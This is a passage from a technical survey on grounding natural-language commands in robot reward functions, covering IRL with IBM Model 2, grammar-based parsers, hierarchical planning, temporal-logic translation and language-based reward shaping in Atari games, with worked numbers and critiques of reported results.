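The sum runs over all available actions, and a larger β means the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the best of four moves has an action value of 0.9, the other three have 0.73, and β is 10. The demonstrator then makes the best move with probability 0.65 and each of the others with probability 0.12. Walking around to the far side of the chair is a good way to start moving it but a poor way to reach the blue room without it. With these numbers, one such step multiplies the odds of the chair task over the walking task by about 5.5, and several steps are usually enough to identify the task.

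The result is a set of weighted examples. Each example pairs the English command with one candidate machine string, and its weight is the probability that the string describes what the person was doing.

Which English word goes with which machine word is still unknown. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with a guess, then alternates between estimating translation probabilities by counting word pairs and using those probabilities to work out the pairs. Two shortened examples are "green room", paired with the string `roomIsGreen room`, and "red room", paired with `roomIsRed room`.

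1. At first, all translations are equally probable, so each English word gives half of its credit to each machine word in its example.
2. The algorithm adds up the credit. `room` has received a full unit from the English word "room", which occurs in both examples, and half a unit each from "green" and "red". `roomIsGreen` has received half a unit from "green" and half from "room".
3. Dividing by the totals gives new probabilities. `room` now produces "green" with probability 0.25, while `roomIsGreen` produces it with probability 0.5.
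4. In the next round, "green" therefore gives two thirds of its credit to `roomIsGreen`. The probability that `roomIsGreen` produces "green" rises to 0.57, and further rounds push it towards 1.

IBM Model 2 re-estimates the alignment probabilities in the same way. In the robot version, each example counts in proportion to its weight, so an unlikely reading of a demonstration has little effect on the vocabulary.

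### From word counts to new houses

The 2012 version used a much cruder language model, which learned how often each word occurred in the commands for each whole task and ignored word order. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues trained it on six sentences, three about taking a star-shaped toy to the green room and three about going there. The model made the new command "Go to green room" almost 500 times more probable under the correct task than under the other. But it made "Go with the star to green" about 25 times more probable under the wrong task, so the robot would have left the star behind. The researchers attributed this error to the weight the model gave to frequent words such as "go". Such a model also has to learn "green" again for every task that involves a green room, whereas IBM Model 2 can reuse the link between "green" and `roomIsGreen`.

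The researchers had to tidy even those six sentences. They had shown animations of the robot to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website and asked for matching instructions. About a third of the replies were badly malformed or inappropriate, according to Vroman. The researchers picked a subset by hand for the experiment, cut irrelevant parts and kept only the last verb of each sentence.

By 2014, MacGlashan and colleagues had two language models that used the same description of tasks, and they tested both on commands from a user study. According to the instructions for the project's public code (jmacglashan, *commandsToTasks*), IBM Model 2 was about 85% accurate on the Mechanical Turk commands. It was trained on those same commands, so its accuracy on new ones was probably lower. The code also includes a stricter test, which trains the model on all but one of the commands and tests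 it on the one left out.

The 2015 system carried out commands in environments outside its training data. MacGlashan and colleagues also transferred the learned model to a robot whose actions differed from those in the demonstrations. This was possible because `blockInRoom` refers to the positions of a chair and a room, not to any movement. A new robot needs a new description of what its actions do, but the words "chair" and "blue" keep their meanings.

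### Learning from reward and punishment

Demonstrations require steering the robot by hand, which takes time and some skill. In the reward-and-punishment version, the trainer types a command and watches the robot attempt the task to which it assigns the highest probability. After each action, the trainer can reward the robot, punish it or do nothing.

The robot treats these rewards as evidence about which task the trainer has in mind, not as something to maximise. In the main experiment, the researchers assumed that the trainer stays silent after 70% of actions, whether right or wrong, and misjudges one action in ten. The probability of a reward is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 after an action that is best for the intended task, and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 after any other. A single reward therefore raises the probability of a task for which the action was best ninefold relative to a task for which it was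 not. If another task becomes the most probable, the robot switches to it at once. When the session ends, the final probabilities become the weights for retraining the translator.

In a small experiment, one of the researchers acted as the trainer and gave seven commands, starting with "go to the green room" and ending with "take the yellow bag to the red room". The robot began with no knowledge of English, but after these commands it correctly interpreted five test commands in a new environment, including one about a purple chair, although the only chair in its training had been blue. By then, `agentInRoom` produced "go" with probability 0.51, and `blockInRoom` produced "take" with probability 0.33.

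The order of the lessons made learning easier. The first four involved only rooms, and the next three had a single object to move, so it was always clear which object the trainer meant. The researchers planned a study with novice users but had not yet run it.

They also repeated the training with punishments only. The robot now assumed that the trainer would rarely stay silent after a mistake, so silence suggested that an action was correct. With the settings they used, silence was more than five times as probable after a correct action as after an incorrect one. The robot misinterpreted two of the seven training commands and one of the five test commands, and it corrected its interpretation of the test command after one punishment.

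This approach does not scale well, because the robot has to plan a solution to every possible task before it can judge the feedback. In a building with 20 movable objects and 10 rooms, the template for moving objects alone would produce 200 tasks. The demonstration version has a similar problem. According to the notes to the public code, IRL is often the slowest part of an experiment.

### Building a goal from grammar

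*Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, 2018) removed the planner from training. It also replaced word-by-word translation with a grammar, so the parser could handle nested phrases such as "the room that the block is in".

The parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar, in which every word has a category that determines what it can combine with. A noun such as "room" has the category N. "The" has the category NP/N, which means that it takes an N on its right and forms a noun phrase, NP. Each word also has a meaning in lambda calculus, a notation for functions. The expression λy.room(y) is a function that takes an object y and returns true if y is a room. A simplified dictionary for "go to the blue room" looks like this:

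| Words | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| go to | S/NP | λz.in(the(λx.agent(x)), z) |
| the | NP/N | λf.the(f) |
| blue | N/N | λf.λy.(blue(y) ∧ f(y)) |
| room | N | λy.room(y) |

The symbol ∧ means "and", and S stands for a complete sentence. The parser combines neighbouring words whose categories fit and applies one meaning to the other:

1. "Blue" takes "room" and gives λy.(blue(y) ∧ room(y)), a test for blue rooms.
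2. "The" takes this test and gives the object that passes it, here the blue room.
3. "Go to" takes that object and gives in(the(λx.agent(x)), the(λy.(blue(y) ∧ room(y)))), which is true when the agent is in the blue room.

The reward is 1 in any state where the final expression is true and 0 elsewhere. When the command arrives, the software identifies what each phrase beginning with "the" refers to, and keeps that referent fixed. Otherwise, in "take the block in the red room to the blue room", the phrase "the block in the red room" would stop referring to the block as soon as it left the red room.

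Each training command comes with pairs of states, one from before the task and one from after. A proposed goal passes if it is false in every "before" state and true in every "after" state. Checking this takes a few lookups, whereas earlier parsers of this type had to plan a whole route for every proposed meaning, including the many wrong ones. The learner starts with a small dictionary of words and their meanings. For an unfamiliar word, it tries the meanings it already has and discards those that produce goals failing the check.

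With 50 training and 20 test commands, the new method learned in 87 seconds. A version that planned routes took about 7 hours when routes were limited to 10 steps and about 13 hours when they were limited to 20. The faster method also scored slightly higher, 0.72 against 0.67, but this gap means little with only 20 test commands.

These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the parser's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of all commands that it gets right). Williams, Rhee and colleagues published a first version of the work under the same title in 2017, with five tasks and 500 commands. Its parser had a precision of 82.7%, a recall of 77% and an F1 of 0.79. The 2018 version reached 0.82 on 23 tasks.

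Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 2,211 commands for the larger study. Each worker saw three pairs of pictures of the same task in different layouts and wrote one command that fitted all three. Some apparently looked only at the first pair, and Williams and colleagues removed 174 faulty commands by hand. Without this cleaning, the F1 was 0.64. Some of the difference from the score with cleaning may come from faulty commands left in the test set, which even a perfect parser could not have matched to the pictures.

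The three layouts help because a single pair of states can fit several goals. If the robot enters the blue room and stops next to a block, "near the block" and "in the blue room" both become true. The F1 score fell from 0.82 with three pairs per command to 0.75 with two and 0.71 with one. The researchers also scored the test commands by checking states, so a wrong goal that fit all three pairs counted as correct. Data that fit several goals are still a problem for robots that learn rewards from demonstrations. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) find that with limited data the learned reward often depends on irrelevant details, and they use a large language model to help identify which details matter.

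Williams and colleagues also tried their parser on a real Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that could drive forward and turn. After the parser had trained on six sentences about going to the green room and moving next to the block, the robot correctly followed "go to the blue room". The starting dictionary already contained "blue", so the parser only had to learn how to use it.

Another command, "get to the right of the block", was meant to make the robot drive around the block. Instead, the planner had the robot push the block until the robot was on its right, because this was quicker. This satisfied the reward function, which did not require the block to stay where it was, though a person hearing the command would assume that it should.

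### What someone has to supply first

Both kinds of system learn word meanings only in terms of predicates, the yes-or-no tests that a programmer has already written. They can learn that "crimson" means `isRed`, but they cannot create a test for "fragile" if none exists. MacGlashan's system also needs the reward templates, and Williams's parser needs its starting dictionary. In the reward-and-punishment version, if the owner asks for something that no template covers, the robot still pursues the most probable listed task.

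The tests also need a symbolic description of the house, with the position, shape and colour of every relevant object. In Cleanup World, the simulator provided this description. With the Turtlebot, a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the block, so the robot did not have to recognise a chair with an ordinary camera. Later researchers trained neural networks to ground language, and some researchers inferred rewards directly from images.

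The planner needs a description of what each action does, which lets it search for a way to reach any end state that the predicates can express. But the rewards in Williams's system check only the outcome, so they cannot represent a command such as "walk carefully along the river". For commands that unfold over time, Williams and colleagues suggested temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and in what order.

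## What if commands differ in detail, combine in new ways or describe a sequence?

The reward functions in MacGlashan's system describe every task at the same level of detail, such as which room the chair should end up in, but people vary the level of detail in their commands. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) quotes a forklift operator who told a trainee to "Grab a pallet" and to "Tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. A robot that plans in small movements can follow the order to tilt back at once, but it may need a very long search to work out how to grab a pallet. If it plans only in terms of whole pallets, it cannot represent the order to tilt back.

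### Planning from the top down

An abstract MDP has states that leave out detail and actions that can be whole subtasks. In *Planning with Abstract Markov Decision Processes*, Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues stack several of these above the ordinary MDP. A projection function turns each detailed state into a coarser one, for instance by replacing a chair's coordinates with the name of the room the chair is in.

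Imagine a house with a green, a red and a blue room in a row, joined by two doorways, with 80 floor cells in all. The robot is in the green room and the chair is in the red one. At the level of cells, there are 80 × 79 = 6,320 ways to place the two. At the level of rooms there are only 9. To take the chair to the blue room, the robot plans as follows:

1. At the top level, which knows only about rooms, it decides to go to the red room and then take the chair to the blue room.
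2. At the middle level, which also includes doors, "go to the red room" becomes "go to the first door, then enter the red room".
3. At the bottom level, "go to the first door" becomes a series of steps north, south, east or west.

The planner works out a subtask's details only when about to carry it out. It never computes a way to take the chair to the green room, because that subtask is not part of any higher-level plan. Many earlier hierarchical methods worked from the bottom up and spent time on subtasks that turned out to be irrelevant.

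In a version of Cleanup World with three rooms, three objects and about 56 million states, the hierarchical planner completed almost every trial after about 5,000 updates to its value estimates, while an ordinary planner needed 320,000. With four rooms and more than 900 million states, the hierarchical planner needed 80,000 updates and the ordinary one 512,000. In a smaller world of 25,000 states, both found the best solution within 500 updates, so the hierarchy was unnecessary.

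Hierarchical plans can be slightly worse than ordinary ones. In a taxi simulation where passengers sometimes change their destination during the trip, the hierarchical planner took 22.5 steps on average, compared with 19.8 for the ordinary planner, because it always finished a drive before replanning. A designer also has to supply the levels of the hierarchy and a model of what each subtask achieves.

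### Inferring the level and the reward together

With this planner in place, the language system has to decide which level a command belongs to as well as what it asks for. Arumugam and colleagues treat this as one choice. For a command c, they look for the level l and the lifted reward function m that are jointly most probable:

(l, m) = argmax Pr(l, m | c)

"Go north a little bit" should map to a single step at the bottom level, and "take the block to the blue room" to a goal at the top level. The planner then starts at the chosen level and works down.

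To collect examples, the researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers videos of ten tasks in Cleanup World and asked for commands at one of the three levels. One bottom-level command for reaching the green room was "Go three down, four over, two up", while a top-level one was "Go to the green room". After removing fewer than 30 faulty commands, they had 3,047 left.

They compared IBM Model 2, the translation method from the 2015 system, with several neural networks. The best was a recurrent network, which reads a command one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises the words so far. It has one output for each pair of level and reward function. *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017), a longer account, adds simpler classifiers to the comparison, including a linear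 support vector machine.

| Model | Correct level | Correct reward function |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2 | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Feed-forward network, ignores word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Linear support vector machine, ignores word order | 94.6% | 72.9% |
| Recurrent network, separate outputs for each level | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent network, one output for each pair | 95.9% | 80.5% |

Arumugam and colleagues' baseline left out the 2015 system's task model and behaviour model, which help to rule out improbable tasks, so 27.3% is not a fair score for the whole system. They attribute the feed-forward network's 36.1% to ignoring word order. But the support vector machine received the same unordered words and scored twice as high, so word order can explain at most a small part of the recurrent network's lead.

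The researchers also trained a recurrent network on commands from one level and tested it on the others, with these results for reward functions:

| Trained on | Tested on fine | Tested on medium | Tested on coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 77.7% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Coarse | 14.2% | 58.6% | 87.9% |

A network trained on the coarsest commands interpreted 87.9% of new coarse commands correctly, but a network trained on the finest interpreted only 23.3% of new coarse commands correctly. Training transfers better between the medium and coarse levels, probably because both refer to rooms by colour. The 77.7% accuracy on fine commands should be treated with some caution because every video started from the same layout. "Three down, four over, two up" leads to the green room only in that layout, so a network that learned this link would be wrong in another house.

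Some errors came from the people giving the commands. The robot in the videos faced south, and a few workers took its point of view and described a step south as north. The network classified 31% of the commands for a step north as south.

The researchers measured planning time on the 2,634 commands that the network interpreted correctly. In the original house, which has about 16,000 states, the hierarchical planner was at least twice as fast as an ordinary one for more than half the commands. It was slower for 23% of them, because setting up several small planning problems takes time, but never by as much as two seconds. In a house twice the size, it was at least eight times as fast for more than half the commands and at least 100 times as fast for a quarter. With the hierarchical planner, the robot could start moving within a second on 90% of tasks in the larger house, whereas the ordinary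 planner took more than 20 seconds on half of them. Without the distance estimate that guided the search at the bottom level, the hierarchy still helped, but much less.

All of this assumes that each command stays at one level of detail, but "Go to the kitchen and take a few steps to your left" mixes two.

### Combinations missing from the training data

The best network of 2017 treated every complete task as a separate label. If its training data included taking the block to the blue room and going to the green room, but not taking the block to the green room, it could not output the missing task. IBM Model 2 could at least reuse what it had learned about the word "green".

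*A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* restores this ability by splitting the answer in two. (The name stands for Deep Recurrent Action/Goal Grounding Network.) One part of the model predicts the type of task and another predicts its argument:

| Command | Type of task | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Walk down four steps | `goDown` | 4 |
| Push the block into the blue room | `blockInRoom` | `roomIsBlue` |
| Enter the green room | `agentInRoom` | `roomIsGreen` |

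In the earlier example of a building with 20 movable objects and 10 rooms, a network with one label per task would need 200 labels for moving objects. A factored network would need 20 outputs for the object and 10 for the room. The researchers did not test the factored network at that scale, and their tasks had only one argument each.

They built two versions. In the joint version, a single recurrent network reads the command, and both predictions start from the same summary of it. The independent version uses two separate networks, each of which reads the command for itself, so that the probability of a task type u with an argument a is

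Pr(u, a | c) = Pr(u | c) × Pr(a | c)

Both versions choose the task type first and then the most probable argument that fits it, so neither can produce a command to go up "red" spaces.

The standard test used new commands for familiar combinations. The zero-shot test used combinations that were absent from training. A model might learn from `goUp 3` and `goDown 4`, for example, and then face a command that means `goUp 4`. Arumugam and colleagues report these accuracies:

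| Model | Actions, standard | Goals, standard | Actions, zero-shot | Goals, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per task | 95.7% | 84.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Joint | 96.3% | 84.5% | 21.1% | 2.4% |
| Independent | 97.1% | 81.0% | 97.0% | 19.1% |

Splitting the answer made little difference on the standard test. The independent version was almost as accurate on unseen actions as on familiar ones. "Four" means the same thing whether the robot is going up or down, and a network that predicts only the number can learn this. The joint version's shared summary biased it towards the pairs it had already seen.

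Unseen goals were much harder. The independent version interpreted only 19.1% of them correctly, and the result varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 12.6 percentage points). The first DRAGGN paper did not include this test, so its overall accuracy of 94.7% covers unseen actions but only familiar goals.

One reason for the difference is that the words in goal commands overlap more. In "Go to the red room", the word "red" gives the destination, but in "Go from the red room to the blue room" it gives the starting point. The data also contained only ten combinations of goal and room, which probably gave the network few chances to separate the two parts.

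None of the models could handle "Go up three steps, then down two steps, then left five steps". Experts had to split such commands into single steps by hand before giving them to the models.

### When the reward depends on the past

Splitting a command into parts works for a list of movements, but some commands restrict the whole route, such as "go to the red room but avoid the blue one". If the reward is 1 for reaching the red room, the robot gets it even after taking a short cut through the blue room. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* ends with a similar command about a red hallway and claims that no traditional reward function can represent it. That claim is too strong, because a designer can end the episode without a reward when the robot enters the forbidden area. The reward then depends only on the robot's current position.

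Commands about order pose a different problem, because the right action in a place can depend on where the robot has already been. Imagine a hall with a yellow room on one side and a blue room on the other. The robot starts in the hall, and its owner says "Go through the yellow room to the blue room". The robot should turn towards the yellow room first, then towards the blue room when it returns to the hall.

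If the reward depends only on the robot's position and its latest move, at least one best policy has the robot take the same action every time it is in the same place. Under such a policy, the robot either goes straight from the hall to the blue room or keeps returning to the yellow room for ever. Neither behaviour carries out the command, so changing the size of the rewards cannot help.

Adding memory to the state solves this. Let q be 0 until the robot has visited the yellow room and 1 afterwards. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the blue room when q is 1. The hall is now two states, (hall, 0) and (hall, 1), and the robot can act differently in each. The correct route takes three moves, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the start. A robot that visits the blue room first gets no reward there and needs five moves in all, so its route is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

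### Translating English into temporal logic

Writing such a memory by hand for every command would defeat the purpose of using English. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs, makes it possible to generate the memory automatically. LTL adds a few symbols to ordinary logic, including ♦ for "eventually", □ for "always" and U for "until". If R, Y and B mean that the robot is in the red, yellow or blue room, some commands look like this:

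| Command | Formula |
|---|---|
| Go to the red room | ♦R |
| Go through the yellow room to the blue room | ♦(Y ∧ ♦B) |
| Go to the red room but avoid the blue room | ♦R ∧ □¬B |
| Avoid the blue room until you reach the red room | ¬B U R |

The second formula means that the robot is in the yellow room at some point and eventually reaches the blue room after that. Standard software converts a formula into an automaton, a machine whose states record how much of the command the robot has fulfilled. For the second formula, these states serve as q. Pairing each state of the house with each state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, called a product MDP, which an ordinary planner can solve. The product MDP can become very large, and in the worst case the computation needed for planning grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

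In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2018), Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues trained a neural translator to turn English commands into these formulas. One recurrent network reads the command, and a second writes the formula one symbol at a time. The probability of a formula is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each of which depends on the command and the symbols before it.

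To produce training data, Mechanical Turk workers looked at pictures of permitted and forbidden routes and wrote a matching command. They tended to say where to go rather than where not to go. When asked for a command that avoids the yellow room, they often named the rooms on the permitted route instead, and the researchers had to relabel those commands by hand. This left 501 commands for Cleanup World, covering 15 formulas, and the researchers added 356 simpler ones from the 2017 data. They also collected 345 commands for a simulated robot that sorts blocks into a bin.

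The translator produced exactly the right formula for about 93% of the Cleanup World commands and 86 to 87% of the sorting commands. The sorting result is less impressive because there were only two formulas to choose between. The researchers then enlarged both datasets by swapping colour words, so that "move to the red room" also yielded "move to the green room". Accuracy rose to about 95% for Cleanup World and 94% for sorting. Near-copies of the same sentence could now appear in both the training and test data, which may explain part of the increase.

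A correct score also means only that the translator matched the formula in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues translate "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" as ♦B ∧ ¬□R. In standard logic, ¬□R requires only that the robot is outside the red room at some moment. Banning the robot from the red room would require □¬R. The printed formula may be a slip in the notation, but if the training data contain it too, a translator that reproduced it would count as correct.

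The translator did poorly on formulas that the researchers had withheld entirely from training. They describe this as an open problem, much like DRAGGN's difficulty with unseen goals. The translator also had trouble with long commands, and it sometimes swapped the room to visit with the room to avoid.

The system also had trouble carrying out the formulas. To keep planning manageable, it used a variant called geometric LTL, in which a requirement such as "always" holds only for a random length of time. If the requirement has a 1% chance of lapsing at each step, it lasts 100 steps on average. The simulated sorting robot, told to put away every block that was not red, obeyed at first, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it picked up a red block after about 5 to 10 blocks had appeared. A higher discount factor would delay this mistake but make planning slower.

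### Sequences at several levels of detail

A command can mix levels of detail and also constrain the route. "Avoid landmark two until you have been to the blue room" mentions both a whole room and a landmark that fills a single cell. A plan made at the level of rooms could lead over the landmark, because that level does not include it. *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Oh, Patel and colleagues, 2019) combines temporal logic with abstract MDPs to handle such commands.

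Their system follows each path through the automaton from start to finish and treats every step as a separate planning problem. The robot receives a large reward for completing the step, a large penalty for breaking a condition on the way and a small penalty for each move. The planner solves each problem at the most detailed level that appears in its conditions. For example, it plans cell by cell for the part of a command about a landmark, but not for a later part about rooms.

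The researchers compared this method with a planner that worked cell by cell throughout, on 100 random tasks in each of two simulated buildings. The new method was faster on 72 tasks in the small building and 86 in the large one. The figure of over 95% in the paper's abstract applies to tasks that mention only rooms and floors. On those, the method was faster in 95 of 100 cases in the small building and in every case in the large one.

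Translation remained the weaker part. Oh and colleagues collected 810 commands for 27 formulas and expanded them to 6,185 commands for 343 formulas, but accuracy still dropped on formulas that were not in the training data. Word order also caused errors. The model sometimes translated "until you go to landmark 1, always avoid the blue room" as an instruction to avoid the landmark until the robot reached the blue room. In demonstrations with a small drone, it translated all the spoken commands correctly.

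Annotating sentences with formulas is expensive because it requires someone who knows the logic. In *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications* (2020), Patel, Pavlick and Tellex instead learned the translation from sentences paired with recorded routes, much as MacGlashan's system had learned rewards from demonstrations. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) applied the idea behind lifted reward functions to temporal logic, using placeholders in the formulas instead of particular places. By 2023, researchers were using large language models for the translation, as in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*.

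## Did language-based reward shaping work in Atari games?

A command that only sets a goal leaves the reward sparse, so from 2017 several research groups used sentences to add rewards along the way. Their agents usually learned faster, but the experiments often leave unclear how much of the gain came from the words. The main test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player moves through a pyramid of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding skulls.

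### A game with few rewards

*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves an agent must make to earn its first points in Montezuma's Revenge: climb down a ladder, jump to a rope, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over a skull, climb a third ladder and take a key. Walking off a platform or touching the skull kills the agent. These moves are all in the first of 24 rooms, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which outplayed people in roughly half of the Atari games, still scored 0 after 200 million frames (screen images).

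A person can describe the way to the key in a few short sentences, and the rooms contain many kinds of objects to describe, such as ropes, doors, crabs and daggers.

### Bonuses for completed commands

In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) gave their agent a list of commands to carry out in order, starting with "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". The agent earned a small bonus on top of the game's own score for each command it completed.

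To detect when a command was complete, the researchers trained two neural networks together. One turns a pair of frames into an embedding, a list of ten numbers, and the other does the same for a command. The system then takes the dot product of the two embeddings by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If the dot product is positive, the command counts as complete.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the current frames gave (2, 1). If the embedding of "Go to the right side of the room" were (1, 0.5), the dot product would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the agent would get its bonus. If the embedding of "Get the key" were (−1, 1), the dot product would be −1, so the agent would not get its bonus yet.

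To collect training data, the researchers played through the game several times and saved the frames. They wrote software that found objects on the screen by matching them to templates, then worked out which of 18 commands each series of frames satisfied. They trained the networks on 15,000 frames and tested them on another 3,000 from a separate playthrough. The networks made very few mistakes, even in the second room when its frames were left out of the training data. The objects in that room also appear in other rooms, so only their arrangement was new.

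After 10 million frames of play, the agent scored 500, while the best of seven other agents with the same amount of training scored 76. After 60 million frames, it scored 3,500, while the highest score on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, was 2,500.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because the other agents had no instructions. Theirs had a walkthrough of eight rooms, with 21 commands for the first room alone. An agent without instructions had also already scored higher. It earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens (intrinsic motivation), and its best run reached 6,600 after 100 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues could not train for that long, but after 10 million frames both agents had explored equally deep into the pyramid. In a table of published scores, *Go-Explore* (2019) lists 3,705 for a DQN agent with this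 kind of bonus, which is close to Kaplan's result.

It is also unclear how much the words contributed. In a preliminary experiment without language, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching hand-picked places in the first room. It scored 400 on average and consistently left the room, so well-placed bonuses alone provided much of the early benefit. There were only 18 fixed commands, so the network could also treat each one as a label. But the commands had the advantage of applying in more than one place. The agent took a long time to learn to climb down its first ladder, but it often climbed down later ones on the first try.

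Before this, the group had tried a hand-coded bonus in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The agent earned extra reward when the paddle was under the ball and was penalized when it lost a life. After 12,000 rounds of training, it scored more than 120 points, over three times as many as an agent without the extra rewards. By 36,000 rounds the two agents were level, and by 100,000 the one with the extra rewards was worse. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that staying under the ball is a poor strategy later in the game, when the ball moves faster than the paddle can.

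The Breakout bonus was not potential-based. As with the bonus for reaching cell B in the corridor, the agent received it again whenever the paddle was in the right place. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could earn the bonus for each item on the list only once per game, so it could not collect the same bonus in a loop. A badly written list could still lead the agent away from a better route.

### Matching sentences to button presses

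Goyal and colleagues designed LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) to use sentences that people had written freely, and to add rewards without changing the best policy.

The researchers began with 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge and cut them into 2,708 three-second clips. Mechanical Turk workers watched the clips and wrote the instructions they would give a friend to play that way. The researchers discarded sets of answers that included generic remarks such as "Good game!" or in which all the answers were nearly the same, which left 6,870 descriptions. They did not correct the spelling, so the data include "ladder dwon and running this away".

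LEARN counts how often the agent has taken each of the game's 18 actions and does not use the screen image. If the agent has moved left on six of ten steps, jumped left on three and done nothing on one, its action-frequency vector contains 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for those actions and 0 for the other 15. A neural network takes this vector and a sentence and estimates the probability that they are related.

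To train the network, the researchers created related examples by pairing vectors from random stretches of each clip with that clip's description. They created unrelated examples by pairing a vector with a description chosen at random from the rest of the data, or a description with a random vector.

While the agent plays, LEARN calculates the vector for the whole episode so far and turns the network's output into a potential:

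φ = p(related) − p(unrelated)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so φ lies between −1 and 1. The language reward is the discounted change in φ. Suppose that the instruction is "go left", the agent steps left, and p(related) rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The potential rises from 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the step pays

0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394

If the agent's next action lowers p(related) back to 0.6, the language reward for that action is −0.402, so the agent cannot build up reward by repeating the cycle. The researchers multiplied the language reward by a weight λ before adding it to the game's reward. For each task, they chose λ and the type of sentence encoder using the other 14 tasks.

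### What the average hides

The tasks were much smaller than the full game. In each of the 15 tasks, the agent had to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Workers wrote three descriptions of each task, and the researchers trained ten agents with each description and ten without language.

After 500,000 steps, agents with language had completed their task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without it. The agents with language reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps.

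However, these averages depend heavily on a few tasks. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) gives approximate results for two of the 15 tasks. On one that required climbing down a ladder, agents succeeded almost 12,000 times with language and about 6,000 times without. That difference adds about 400 to the average across all 15 tasks, almost two thirds of the total gain of 626. On a harder task, even the agents with language succeeded only about 90 times.

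The results for individual tasks are therefore better evidence. Agents with language learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one, with no significant difference on the other three. Goyal and colleagues also tested the final policies without further training. Those learned with language were significantly better on eight tasks and not significantly different on the other seven.

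One task provides some evidence that the content of the sentences mattered. The agent had to go left, pass under some skulls and climb down a ladder. Two descriptions mentioned both going left and going down the ladder, and agents given either one learned significantly faster. The third description, "move to the left and go under the skulls", left out the ladder. With that description, LEARN gave lower scores to agents that pressed "down" more often, and learning was not significantly faster. The experiments did not include runs with deliberately mismatched sentences, which would have been a stronger test.

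### Why "jump" went wrong

The task on which language slowed learning had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". Goyal and colleagues measured the correlation, from −1 to 1, between LEARN's score and the frequency of each action. For this description, the correlation was a sensible 0.50 for moving down but only 0.07 for jumping. It was 0.51 for moving left and 0.52 for jumping left, although the description doesn't mention left, so the agent was in effect rewarded for moving in an irrelevant direction.

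The researchers suggest two reasons. Players usually jump while moving, so the recordings contain few pure jumps to learn from. People also use "jump" for jumping on the spot, jumping left and jumping right, which are separate actions in the game. Counting actions may add to the problem, because following the instruction "jump once" in an episode of 100 steps changes the action's entry in the vector by only 0.01.

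Because LEARN doesn't use the screen, it cannot distinguish jumping over a skull from jumping over nothing. Goyal and colleagues think their method works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. For example, an agent that often presses "down" is probably on a ladder. The method would not work for an instruction like "take the chair to the blue room", because the same movements could take the chair to many different places.

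Counting actions also loses their order. Thirty steps left and then ten down produce the same vector as ten down and then thirty left. Only the first route matches "go left, then down", but the network must give both the same score, however well it encodes the sentence.

The reward also becomes weaker during an episode. One more press of a button can change that button's share of the actions so far by about 0.09 after 10 steps, but by only 0.005 after 200. LEARN is therefore most sensitive at the start, when there is the least evidence about what the agent is doing.

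### How far the guarantee goes

The shaping theorem applies to potentials that depend only on the state. LEARN's potential depends on the actions taken so far, so the same game state can have different potentials in two episodes. Goyal and colleagues solve this by adding the action counts to the state. The counts do not affect what happens in the game or its rewards, so a policy that is optimal without them is still optimal with them. LEARN's potential then depends only on the enlarged state, and the theorem applies. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar argument for potentials that depend on all the states the agent has visited.

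This result applies to the enlarged MDP. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the state or history must contain enough information to calculate the potential. LEARN changes only the reward and does not add the action counts to what the agent observes, so the same button press on the same screen can earn different rewards. This does not change which policy is best, but it probably makes the rewards harder to predict and learn from.

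A more serious gap concerns the end of an episode, where the potential has to be zero. LEARN's definition makes no exception for the last step, and the proof does not discuss it. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and λ is 1, and compare two episodes:

- In the first, the agent reaches the goal on step 50. The discounted reward is 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.61. Its button presses fit the description poorly, so the final potential is −0.3, which adds 0.99⁵⁰ × (−0.3) ≈ −0.18. The total is 0.43.
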